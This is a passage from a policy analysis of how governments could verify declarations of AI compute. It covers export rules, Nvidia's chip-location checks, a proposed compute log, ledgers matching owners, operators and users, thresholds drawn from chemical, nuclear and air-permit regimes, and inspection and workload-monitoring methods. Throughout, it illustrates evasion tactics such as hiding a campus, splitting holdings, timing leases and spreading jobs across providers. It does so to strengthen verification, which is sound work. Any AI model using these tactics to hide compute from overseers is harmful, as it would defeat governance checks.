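WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the duty extends to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including a data-centre operator that had no part in importing it. Later switching the hardware to a prohibited use counts as a transfer and also needs a licence. Suppose Operator B was outside the United States and reassigned 800 H100s from its small customers to a company with a Chinese parent. It would need a licence even though the chips stayed in place, because they have a combined score of about 12.7 million. Chemical and nuclear declarations have no comparable rule for equipment that changes users without moving.

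The rule also addresses operators who avoid asking about their customers. A supplier must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anybody in a restricted country owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A declaration regime could apply a similar presumption, counting chips with no named user as training capacity until the operator showed otherwise.

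The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the government gets a monthly report of the transactions. The report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. Law firms disagree on who must file it. WilmerHale says the supplier must, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the American recipients must. If a declaration rule left the same doubt, each company could wait for another to file.

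It is uncertain how long these requirements will last and how firmly the government will enforce them. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls. Congress has not passed a bill that would extend the controls to remote access. ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese firm could still rent chips in Virginia. Because the rule targets restricted customers, it would not produce a total for a company like Lab L unless Lab L came from or served a restricted country.

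### Nvidia's location requirement

A chipmaker can help check the declarations of all the other filers. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A government could use such a list to find an owner that had failed to declare a purchase.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to provide more information about where their chips are, for use in US government audits (The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*). Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They will have to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies each product's identity and location, and Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery. Infobae's *Nvidia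 exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that the starting date, the chip generations covered and the consequences of refusal are unknown.

Press accounts differ on who verifies the chips. Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles as it tightens checks* describes a tool that customers use to verify their own chips for an audit. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* describes one that Nvidia uses to verify them. A check by Nvidia could help confirm a declaration, but a customer's own report is another declaration.

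The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Oracle alone delivered about three times that many to its AI cloud customers in one summer. The requirement also leaves out neoclouds in the United States and chips from other makers, such as Google's TPUs. Even with full coverage, a chip's identity and location would not show which tenant was using it.

### Dean and Larsen's compute log

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) puts the duty to file on the AI company. It proposes slowing AI development by limiting the share of a company's computing that goes into making its models more capable. An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, includes the simpler option of requiring companies to use all their computing for inference. Either limit requires someone to know what a company's chips are being used for.

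Under Dean and Larsen's plan, each company would keep a database that accounts for every GPU-hour it uses. Each job's entry would record the chip type, the time window and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs would also link to their code, their datasets and any further jobs or AI agents they started. Entries for inference would record the model and the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

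The company would convert all the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. It would then use AI classifiers and human reviewers to decide which jobs improve AI capabilities, and estimate how much capacity was idle. In one invented example, 64% of the computing goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 2% to customer use that later feeds into training. Another 4% goes to classifiers that look for misuse, 4% goes to other research, and 7% is idle. In a comparison case with a slowdown, capabilities research falls to 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

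The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error rate. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it classed as not improving capabilities, and an outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that AI companies publish under SB 53, a California law, then moving to financial disclosures or another channel that carries real liability. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that further auditing measures could keep the error around 6% even during a slowdown.

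Since the log covers the compute a company uses, rented machines should count as much as its own. Lab L would have to account for all 31,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10.4 million H100-equivalent hours in two weeks. Dean and Larsen list "external compute" among the attacks that worry them most, and recommend that each report explicitly deny using it. The company's leaders would then be answerable if the denial were false, but an auditor would still need a way to detect that.

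Suppose Lab L's log leaves out Campus 2, where all 8,000 H100-equivalents do capabilities research. The log contains 7.7 million hours and reports 20% of them, about 1.5 million, as capabilities research. The hidden work adds 2.7 million hours, so the true share is about 41%. Every entry in the log could be correct, and the published percentages would look normal. Operator B's records would reveal the omission, because they would show 13,000 H100-equivalents rented to Lab L, and Lab L's log includes only 5,000 of them. But an auditor would need the place, the supplier and the chips' serial numbers to compare the log with an operator's return, and the basic table of log fields has no columns for these.

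### A matching ledger

Suppose that everybody on the two campuses files, and that Operator C gets the numbers for its hall from its tenants. Each group of filers then accounts for all the chips:

| Filers | Returns (H100-equivalents) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owners | Operator A 18,000; Operator B 20,000; Firm F 1,000; other colocation tenants 2,000 | 41,000 |
| Operators | Operator A 18,000; Operator B 20,000; Operator C 3,000 | 41,000 |
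| Users | Lab L 31,000; small customers 7,000; Firm F 1,000; other colocation tenants 2,000 | 41,000 |

A verifier who added the operators' and users' returns would get 82,000, and adding the owners' returns would bring the total to 123,000. If only users with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents had to file, the verifier would see Lab L's 31,000 and miss about a quarter of the chips. Collecting returns from both operators and users is still worthwhile because the verifier can use each set to find omissions in the other, but the returns have to be matched before they are added up.

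In a matching ledger, each group of chips has one line, and the filings fill in its columns:

| Place | Chip owner | Operator | User | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A's building, Campus 1 | Operator A | Operator A | Lab L | 18,000 |
| Operator B's building, Campus 1 | Operator B | Operator B | Lab L | 5,000 |
| Operator B's building, Campus 1 | Operator B | Operator B | 40 small customers | 7,000 |
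| Operator C's hall, Campus 1 | Firm F | Operator C | Firm F | 1,000 |
| Operator C's hall, Campus 1 | Other tenants | Operator C | Other tenants | 2,000 |
| Campus 2 | Operator B | Operator B | Lab L | 8,000 |
| **Total** | | | | **41,000** |

Serial numbers are the surest way to match operators' declarations with users'. Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* reported that a 2024 paper by researchers from OpenAI and several universities included the idea of a global registry with a unique identifier for every AI chip. If Operator B lists a serial number that no user claims, the chip is idle or somebody is using it without declaring it. A number that appears in Lab L's declaration but in no operator's could point to an undeclared site. If two companies each claim sole use of the same chip on the same day, one of them is wrong or has sublet it. Customers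 of a shared cloud service usually won't know which chips they are using, so Operator B would have to file for its 40 small customers as a group.

Reporting the location of compute shows inspectors where to look and separates the 5,000 H100-equivalents that Lab L gets from Operator B on Campus 1 from the 8,000 it gets on Campus 2. If Lab L reported only a total of 13,000 from Operator B, the verifier could check the total but not how it was divided between States X and Y.

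If operators and users name the other party to each contract, the verifier can match the customers that operators report with the suppliers that users report. This is most useful where a broker is involved. If Lab L rented its 5,000 H100-equivalents on Campus 1 through a broker, Operator B would report the broker as its customer and Lab L would report the broker as its supplier. The verifier could guess that the two entries referred to the same chips, but could confirm it only with serial numbers or the broker's own declaration. Brokers should therefore have to file even though they neither own nor run any chips.

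The ledger would contain customer lists that operators regard as commercial secrets. Dean and Larsen's percentages could be public, but the returns behind the ledger would probably have to stay with the verifier.

### When a lease changes during the reporting period

Each line of the ledger also needs a start date and an end date. Suppose that on day 61 of a 90-day quarter, Operator B takes 3,000 H100-equivalents from its shared cloud service and rents them to Lab L. Lab L's total rises from 31,000 to 34,000 that day, and the small customers' total falls from 7,000 to 4,000.

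Accurate reports can still give the wrong total if they use different dates. If Lab L reports its holding as of the last day and Operator B reports the small customers' use as of the first, the users' total, including the 3,000 chips in Operator C's hall, is 44,000, because the 3,000 chips that changed hands are counted twice. If the dates are reversed, those chips are not counted and the total is 38,000.

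A common reporting date would remove the error, but Lab L could give chips up just before that date and take them back afterwards. Multiplying each holding by the number of days it lasted covers the whole quarter:

| User | Calculation | H100-equivalent days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab L | 31,000 × 60 + 34,000 × 30 | 2,880,000 | 32,000 |
| Small customers | 7,000 × 60 + 4,000 × 30 | 540,000 | 6,000 |
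| Firm F and other colocation tenants | 3,000 × 90 | 270,000 | 3,000 |
| **Total** | 41,000 × 90 | **3,690,000** | **41,000** |

The total now matches the number of chips on the two campuses, but the average does not show Lab L's peak of 34,000. If a rule applied to users with more than 33,000 H100-equivalents, a return that gave only the quarterly average would put Lab L below the threshold, even though it had been above it for a month. Operator B and Lab L should therefore both report the change and its date, with the serial numbers of the 3,000 H100-equivalents, and leave the averaging to the verifier.

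## When should separate holdings be counted together?

A matching ledger can show who owns, runs and uses each group of chips, but a law still has to specify which companies must file. Most proposals use a size threshold, which requires a rule for when to add holdings together. Suppose States X and Y require a report on any holding above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Depending on the rule, Lab L has either one holding of 31,000 or three of 18,000, 8,000 and 5,000, of which only the first is above the threshold.

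### The same chips under six rules

| Rule for adding up | Holdings above 10,000 | Reported | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each operator at each place | Operator A 18,000; Operator B on Campus 1 12,000 | 30,000 | 11,000 |
| Place | Campus 1 33,000 | 33,000 | 8,000 |
| Operator | Operator A 18,000; Operator B 20,000 | 38,000 | 3,000 |
| Chip owner, including its corporate group | Operator A 18,000; Operator B 20,000 | 38,000 | 3,000 |
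| User | Lab L 31,000 | 31,000 | 10,000 |
| Joint workload | One training run across the fibre link 26,000 | 26,000 | 15,000 |

Adding up by operator counts the most chips, but the largest figure on the forms would be Operator B's 20,000. Unless the forms also named customers, a verifier could not tell that Lab L was using 31,000. Adding up by user counts fewer chips but would identify Lab L as the company most able to carry out a large training run.

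The owner rule gives the same result as the operator rule here because Operators A and B own the chips they run. The results would differ if Operator B put Campus 2 into a subsidiary. The subsidiary would be a separate operator with 8,000 and would not have to report, whereas a rule covering the whole corporate group would still count 20,000. Users need a similar rule, or Lab L could split its rentals among four subsidiaries with 7,750 each.

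The joint-workload total is the least stable of the six. It would fall from 26,000 to 18,000 if Lab L stopped using Campus 2 for training.

### Thresholds in the chemical and nuclear treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a threshold for a plant site's total output and, for some chemicals, a lower threshold for each plant. For most carbon-based chemicals outside the Convention's three schedules, a state must declare a site if its plants together synthesised more than 200 tonnes in the previous year. The state must also declare the site if any one plant made more than 30 tonnes of a single such chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas.

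A site with three plants that each make 80 tonnes of an ordinary solvent must be declared, because their combined 240 tonnes is above the 200-tonne site threshold. A site with two plants that each make 25 tonnes of the same phosphorus compound does not have to be declared, because neither plant reaches the 30-tonne plant threshold and their combined 50 tonnes is below the site threshold.

For Schedule 3 chemicals, the treaty requires a declaration when a single plant's output exceeds 30 tonnes, but allows routine inspections only when the whole plant site's output exceeds 200 tonnes. A compute regime could likewise require reports on fairly small holdings and reserve inspections for users or campuses whose combined holdings are large.

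Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement of 1972, a state can ask the agency to exempt small quantities of nuclear material, but the agreement caps the total exempted across the whole country. The cap for plutonium and enriched uranium combined is one kilogram, with uranium counting for less the lower its enrichment. One kilogram of plutonium would use up the allowance, as would five kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%. Other materials have separate caps, such as 10 tonnes for natural uranium and 20 tonnes for thorium, and the IAEA's board can raise all of these caps.

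Twenty laboratories with 50 grams of plutonium each could all be exempt, but a twenty-first could not. An ordinary threshold does not limit the total exempted, because any number of holders can stay just below it. If State X could exempt no more than 5,000 H100-equivalents in total, it could not exempt both the 7,000 used by Operator B's small customers and the 3,000 in Operator C's hall. The drawback is that the state has to count its exempt chips to know whether it is within the cap, so small holders still need to report their holdings to someone.

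### Common control in American air permits

American regulators have long had to decide whether neighbouring sources of air pollution count as one. Under the Clean Air Act, a new "major" source needs a permit with tighter pollution controls and more public consultation than a minor one. A developer can therefore gain if regulators treat its equipment as two minor sources instead of one major one.

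The US Environmental Protection Agency treats facilities as one pollution source if they belong to the same industrial grouping, stand on contiguous or adjacent land, and are under common control, as it explained in a letter to Pennsylvania's regulator (EPA 2018). The test dates from 1980, after a court held that a source should match the "common sense notion of a plant".

Neither the Act nor the agency's regulations define common control. The agency first borrowed the definition from securities law, which is the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, contracts or other means. Over the years it also began to consider shared staff, management and equipment, and whether one business depended on the other. In some cases, it found common control merely because one company could influence how much the other produced.

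The letter concerned a landfill that planned to pipe its gas to a neighbouring company, Meadowbrook, for processing into fuel. Although the two had no owners in common, they might have counted as one source under the broad reading, because the landfill would normally rely on Meadowbrook to dispose of its gas and could affect Meadowbrook's output. But the landfill could burn the gas in its own flares, and Meadowbrook was looking for other suppliers, so some of the agency's earlier decisions supported treating them as separate sources.

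EPA responded by narrowing its reading. It now treats one company as controlling another only if it can dictate a decision that the other cannot avoid and that affects whether air-permit rules apply to the other company or whether it complies with them. Providing a neighbour's security guards, for example, does not count as control. EPA thought it unfair to hold a company responsible for a neighbour it could only influence, and doubted that an official at one company could truthfully certify the other's compliance.

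The narrower reading makes it easier to treat businesses as separate, and EPA cautioned against using it to split a source artificially. The letter does not bind states that run their own approved permit programmes, so they can reach their own conclusions.

### Data centres and their power plants

A dispute over two data-centre campuses in San Antonio concerns whether the campuses and their power plants count as one source. Vantage is developing the campuses, and VoltaGrid owns the gas plants there, according to Texas Public Radio's *Environmental groups threaten lawsuit over West Side San Antonio data centers* (2026). The projects include 151 backup diesel generators and 423 megawatts of primary generating capacity that serves the data centres rather than the grid (Texas Public Radio, 2026).

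Three environmental groups claim that the companies divided the projects into minor sources to avoid a major permit. Two of the groups sued in September (Beck, *AI Data Centers Accused Of Skirting Enviro Permits In Texas*, 2026). Vantage says it is committed to complying with the law. In *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026), WilmerHale calls the question novel and expects such challenges especially where a data centre and its power plant are developed together or depend on each other economically.

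VoltaGrid's separate ownership probably helps the companies under EPA's narrower reading, unless Vantage's contract lets it dictate how the gas plants run. Under the older reading, building a power plant to serve a single data centre would have been stronger evidence of common control. The court may never decide this point. In November the developers argued that private groups had unconstitutionally taken over executive power by suing (Mehta 2026, *Data Center Cos. Challenge Constitutionality Of Citizen Suits*).

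In New Mexico, the developers of Project Jupiter, a campus for OpenAI and Oracle, first sought permits for two separate gas-fired microgrids. The Albuquerque Journal reported projected nitrogen oxide emissions of 248.9 and 249.97 tons a year, just below the 250 tons at which each microgrid would have been a major source. Together they would have emitted almost 500 tons a year. Under a compute threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, two holdings that fell short by the same percentages would have 9,956 and 9,999.

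In April 2026, the developers announced that they would instead build a single microgrid that uses fuel cells (Bowling, 2026, *NM Project Jupiter data center developers announce new plans for generating power*). The New Mexico Environment Department's July draft of its *Statement of Basis* (2026) treats the microgrid as a separate source for now. Different companies own and operate the microgrid and the data centre, and the developers expect the data centre to need no air permit. If the department later counted the two as one source, each might keep its own permit, but their combined emissions would determine which requirements applied. A compute regime could likewise let Operators A and B file separately but use their combined total to decide what Lab L must do.

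Virginia, which has many data centres close together, has published distances for deciding when two count as adjacent. The Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Permits Guidelines* (2025), from the state's Department of Environmental Quality, assume that the sites have a common owner:

| Distance between property boundaries | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.125 miles (about 200 metres) | Adjacent |
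| 0.125 to 0.25 miles | Case by case |
| 0.25 miles (about 400 metres) or more | Not adjacent |

The guidelines also cover developers who build in stages. For minor permits, the regulator looks back over five years when deciding which stages to add together, but the major-source programme has no fixed period. Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026) describes the problem of staged building at Abilene, where the developers began with minor air permits. They have built 10 gas turbines and 62 backup generators, and want to add 41 turbines and 18 generators. Staged building is easier to handle for chips, because a threshold can apply to everything installed on the campus, whenever it arrived.

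One permit can cover a campus shared by several companies. Virginia DEQ (2024) issued a single permit, covering 294 generators, for a campus in Gainesville to a property owners' association and five companies, one per building. The Washington State Department of Ecology's *Technical Support Document for Preliminary Determination* (2015) describes a landlord that planned to lease data-centre space to independent tenants and submitted the application for all 44 backup generators itself. Operator C's case differs because the tenants own the equipment that matters in its hall.

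### Whose control matters for AI chips?

In the example, the air-permit test gives the same result as counting each operator separately at each place. Operators A and B are neighbours on Campus 1, but neither controls the other. Operator B controls its machines on both campuses, but the campuses are 60 km apart. Only the holdings of 18,000 and 12,000 on Campus 1 would be above the threshold.

A distance limit makes more sense for pollution that is most concentrated near its source than for networked chips, so a compute rule could drop the adjacency requirement and keep the control requirement.

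EPA's narrower reading also offers a way to decide whose control should count, based on who can dictate the decisions that the rule is about. If the rule requires a list of chips and their locations, those decisions belong to the operators, which install and move the chips. If the rule limits training, the main decision is what the chips compute, and Lab L makes it for all 31,000 chips that it rents as bare metal. A compute regime could do both, listing the chips under their operators but counting them toward Lab L's total.

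Lab L's control is incomplete, since Operator A could switch off its machines or decline to renew the lease. But Operator A could not use those machines to train a model for Lab L's benefit without Lab L's involvement. The broader reading of control, based on influence, would be harder to apply. In the example, Operator A depends on Lab L for all its business and Operator B depends on it for much of its own, so a regulator might combine both operators and their other customers into one holding of 38,000. The 40 small customers would then count toward Lab L's total only because they shared a supplier with it.

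### Small customers and missed capacity

The 10,000 H100-equivalents that the user rule misses belong to Operator B's 40 small customers, who average 175 each, and to the tenants in Operator C's hall. A threshold low enough to make all 40 customers file would add 40 forms to cover 17% of the chips.

The omission matters little if the customers are unrelated and use their chips for separate jobs, but it matters more if one company is behind several accounts or a single user stays just below the threshold. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits training to 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of peak 8-bit speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform that many in about a day and a half, and 10²⁶ in nearly five months. A reporting threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents might therefore be reasonable for a limit of 10²⁶, but it is much too high for a limit of 10²⁴.

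Operators could do most of the reporting. They could be required to name every customer with more than 500 H100-equivalents and give a single total for the rest. Operator C would have to name Firm F, and Operator B would name only those of its 40 customers above the threshold. The verifier could then add up each named customer's chips across all operators, and small customers would not have to file anything. The verifier would still miss users who rented 500 or fewer from each of many suppliers, so a user whose total exceeded 10,000 should itself have to report.

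### Responses to training below the threshold

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that training methods that need less communication between groups of chips weaken thresholds set on single clusters. Proposed responses include lower thresholds, a limit on memory, chip registries and information sharing between cloud providers.

Lower thresholds leave less capacity outside the rules. In the example, a threshold of 5,000 would bring in Campus 2 even if each operator reported each place separately, and a threshold of 2,000 would also bring in Operator C's hall. Barnett (2026) objects in *The Closing Window* that lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters makes tracking harder and more intrusive. Barnett works at the institute that published the draft treaty. The treaty's definition of a covered chip cluster already starts at just over 16 H100-equivalents,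 and going much lower would bring in more small laboratories and businesses.

Barnett, citing a 2026 proposal by Rahman, suggests that capping the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough. A cluster that exceeded either the memory cap or the computing limit would need monitoring. The cap would account for differences in memory, which H100-equivalents don't measure. Nvidia's H200 performs about as many operations as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so 16 of either count the same under a computing limit. Because large models need a lot of memory, the cap would restrict what an unmonitored cluster could work on.

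Running a finished model also takes memory. Barnett puts the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the largest open models at around one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory. A memory limit low enough to constrain training could therefore apply to a hospital or university that only wanted to run such a model. The rule would also have to specify whether it counted only the memory attached to the AI chips or all the memory in the servers.

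Ansari notes that a proposal for pausing AI development worldwide includes chip registries. A verifier could use a registry to add up an owner's chips across many small sites, including those too small to meet any threshold. The registry could miss smuggled chips, which Barnett points out may have no formal records to trace. A registry of owners would also miss Lab L, which only rents chips, unless it recorded every rental.

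Cloud providers could fill part of this gap, but Kryś and colleagues expect that a job split among several providers will be difficult to detect unless the providers share information. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which each provider adds up a customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at certain fractions of a regulatory threshold. The provider would not need to see the customer's data or code. Counting chip-hours also covers customers who use fewer chips for longer.

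Each provider sees only the computing time that a customer uses with it. A threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents running continuously equals 7.2 million hours in a 30-day month. A customer running 4,000 at each of three providers would use 8.6 million hours in total but only 2.9 million at each, so a warning set at half the threshold would not go off anywhere. To find the total, the providers would have to combine their figures, which would disclose their customers to competitors. They could send the figures to a regulator instead, but they would have to trust it with their customer lists. Even then, the total would leave out chips that the customer owned itself or rented in a country whose providers did not take part.

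## How can inspectors check a site that several tenants share?

Adding up a customer's chips across several providers works only if the providers' figures are accurate. Inspectors at a shared site can check whether its boundary and chip count match the declaration, and whether the workloads running on the chips match the declared use. A site can pass one of these checks and fail another.

### Looking for space that nobody declared

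The boundary check starts with building plans. The IAEA compares a nuclear facility's declared design with the building itself, partly through visits during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centres, where a hidden room could hold undeclared chips. At a shared site, the landlord has drawings of the building, each operator has drawings of its own halls, and a colocation tenant may have only a sketch of its cage. Inspectors would have to overlay these and look for floor space that appears on none of them.

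Satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, can reveal buildings missing from the declaration. Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to stronger checks. At a shared site, the images also cannot show where one company's space ends and another's begins inside a building.

Electricity data can help inspectors look for undeclared chips. The declared chips on Campus 1 should draw about 46 megawatts. If the substation supplied 51 megawatts, the extra 5 could power about 3,600 more H100s, although offices, ordinary servers or inefficient cooling might also explain the difference. A meter on each building would narrow the search, and in Operator C's hall each cage would need its own meter.

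The orientation tour that American guidance recommends for chemical complexes would also work here. On Campus 1, inspectors could follow the power lines out from the substation, then visit the cooling plant and the rooms where fibres from different buildings meet. They could check that every power line and fibre leads to a place listed in the declaration without looking inside Firm F's cage.

### Negotiated perimeters

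A state that suspects another of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection and draw the perimeter of the area it wants inspected. The perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building and cannot cut through an existing security fence. The host state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country.

If the host objects to the requested perimeter, it must propose an alternative within 24 hours of the team's arrival. The alternative can be larger but must contain the whole requested area. The two sides may negotiate for up to 72 hours at the site, after which the host's version stands. In any case, the host must give inspectors access inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. In the meantime, the host records the vehicles that leave, and inspectors can watch the exits.

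This procedure suits a shared campus because the perimeter does not depend on who owns or rents each part. Another state could draw it around Operator C's hall, and State X could propose the campus fence instead. The halls of Operators A and B would then be inside the final perimeter, but inspectors could not enter them automatically, because the two sides negotiate access to each place. One permitted compromise lets inspectors choose a certain number or percentage of buildings to inspect, or of rooms within a sensitive building. They could choose cages in the colocation hall the same way.

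Other parts of the procedure would need to change. It lets the host log off computers to protect secrets, which would hide what a compute inspector had come to see. Inspectors watching the gates would see anyone removing Operator C's 3,000 chips, which would fill about 94 racks at 32 chips each, but an operator can stop a computing job without taking anything out of the building. A compute agreement should therefore require the host to preserve job and network records from the moment it receives notice. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so there is little experience of how the negotiations would go.

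### Counting a sample of racks

Checking every chip on a large campus would take too long, so inspectors would compare serial numbers with the declaration in a random sample of racks. Suppose Operator B's 12,000 H100-equivalents on Campus 1 are all H100s, in 375 racks of 32. The declaration is wrong about 15 racks, or 4%, because chips are missing, extra or of a different type. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a formula for random checks of data records that also works for racks:

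chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − share of wrong entries)^(number checked).

For 50 racks this gives 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%. The exact figure is 89%, because inspectors would not check the same rack twice. The table gives exact figures for other cases.

| Racks with a wrong entry | Racks checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 375 | 50 | 89% |
| 15 of 375 | 67 | 95% |
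| 4 of 375 | 50 | 44% |
| 4 of 375 | 197 | 95% |
| 1 of 375 | 357 | 95% |

Four racks hold 128 H100s, eight times the threshold for a covered chip cluster in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, yet a sample of 50 racks would miss all four more often than not. Sampling is efficient for finding large discrepancies, but inspectors would have to check nearly every rack to reliably find a discrepancy in just one.

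The calculation assumes that inspectors can choose any rack in the building. If they could enter only Lab L's rows, they would be sampling from about 156 racks. A sample of 50 would almost certainly find at least one of the 15 wrong entries if all 15 were in those rows, but it would find none if all 15 were among the other customers' 219 racks.

How high the chance of detection should be is a political judgement that mathematics cannot settle. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected a judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

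### Seals, cameras and signal delay

Seals and cameras help keep a count valid between visits. A numbered seal on a storage room, a cage door or an unused fibre port shows whether anyone has opened it. Seals are less practical on racks in daily use, because technicians would need to log each opening when they replace failed parts. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras like those the IAEA uses, and note that data centres already have security cameras. At a shared site, cameras over the loading docks and common corridors could record equipment moving in and out without filming the tenants' screens.

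*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a researcher's working draft, advises against relying on seals alone. It proposes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the people entering and leaving, and the cabling of the verifier's devices, along with checks on random samples of seals and sensors. Baker and colleagues also propose tracing a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction. This tracing could reveal that a chip had left Campus 1 for an undeclared site, even if the rack count had missed it.

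A verifier can also test a chip's location remotely. It sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key in its hardware, and the verifier times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Signals travel about a third more slowly in optical fibre, and network equipment and signing add delay. These delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

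The two campuses in the example are 60 kilometres apart, so if a verifier's server on Campus 1 received a chip's reply in less than 0.4 milliseconds, the chip could not be on Campus 2. But if signing the reply alone took a millisecond, the test could not distinguish the two campuses. It also could not realistically distinguish Operator A's building from Operator B's, because an extra 500 metres of fibre adds only about five microseconds to the round trip. Signal delay is therefore better for detecting that a chip has moved to a distant country than for checking boundaries on a shared campus.

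### What the provider can see

Workloads are the hardest to check because a rack looks much the same whatever it is computing. Inspectors can begin with the provider's records, whose contents depend on the type of contract.

| Contract | What the provider can normally see | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud | The customer's account, the machines in use at any time, chip-hours, storage and network traffic; for some managed services, also the type of job | The content of encrypted data, and the customer's use of other clouds |
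| Bare-metal rental | Which machines the customer has and for how long, each server's power use and temperature, and the amount and destination of traffic | The customer's programs, data and models |
| Colocation | Each cage's power use, visits, deliveries, and cables that the host installed | The exact number of chips and almost everything about the software |

Heim and colleagues think billing records and basic technical data can probably distinguish large-scale training from inference. Their view is therefore more convincing for cloud and bare-metal rental than for colocation. Operator B could see that Lab L's 5,000 H100-equivalents were exchanging heavy traffic and drawing steady power, which would suggest training, but it could not see which model they were training. Operator C might know only that Firm F's cage was drawing 1.4 megawatts.

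People who work at the site can tell inspectors some of what they would otherwise miss. Hindustan Times' *What it’s like to work in one of America’s data centers* describes a data centre in Ashburn, Virginia, where Digital Realty leases space to large technology companies. The staff includes security guards, people who source materials, and technicians who look after customers' cables. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes among the easiest measures to introduce quickly, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Sharing a site may help, because the landlord, operator and tenants each have their own employees, and people who work for different employers would find it harder to agree on a false story.

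### Measuring the work from outside

Technical checks on workloads are less ready than inspections and interviews. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that training across many small data centres will become practical, so their assessment allows for sites as small as Operator C's hall. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, thinks a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, but that better tools could let the data centres reopen.

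A sensor on a chip's power supply gives evidence of what the chip is doing without access to the software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested one on a single Nvidia H200 running a small language model. The monitor learned what the current looked like when the chip was idle, reading prompts or writing answers, and then flagged anything different. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work.

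Kimpson also cites two 2026 studies that trained classifiers on labelled examples of AI training and other work. The classifiers were 97% and 98% accurate, but detection rates were much lower for some kinds of disguised training.

Monitoring a data hall is much harder than monitoring a single chip. If each of Operator B's 12,000 chips on Campus 1 raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 1,360 an hour. They might safely ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would probably trigger many at once. But we cannot tell from Kimpson's experiment how often many chips would raise false alarms at the same time.

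Baker and colleagues would also use sensors for compute accounting, which compares the chips' total activity with the declared work. Chips that use more power than the declared jobs need may also be doing undeclared work. The estimate would be rough, because a chip may use anything from under 1% to about 90% of its capacity, depending on the hardware and the job. One sensor per rack would be simpler to install than one per chip, but less precise.

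Network monitoring can also provide evidence. Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a device on every data connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device converts the traffic into hashes, which are short codes that change if the data changes but do not reveal its content. The verifier keeps the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator must submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

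By the formula used for the racks, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1% of the records were false. The number of checks needed stays the same however much traffic the site handles. The device is meant to prevent an undeclared job's results from leaving unnoticed, though it would not stop the job from running. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device and expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

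### Re-running work and proving results

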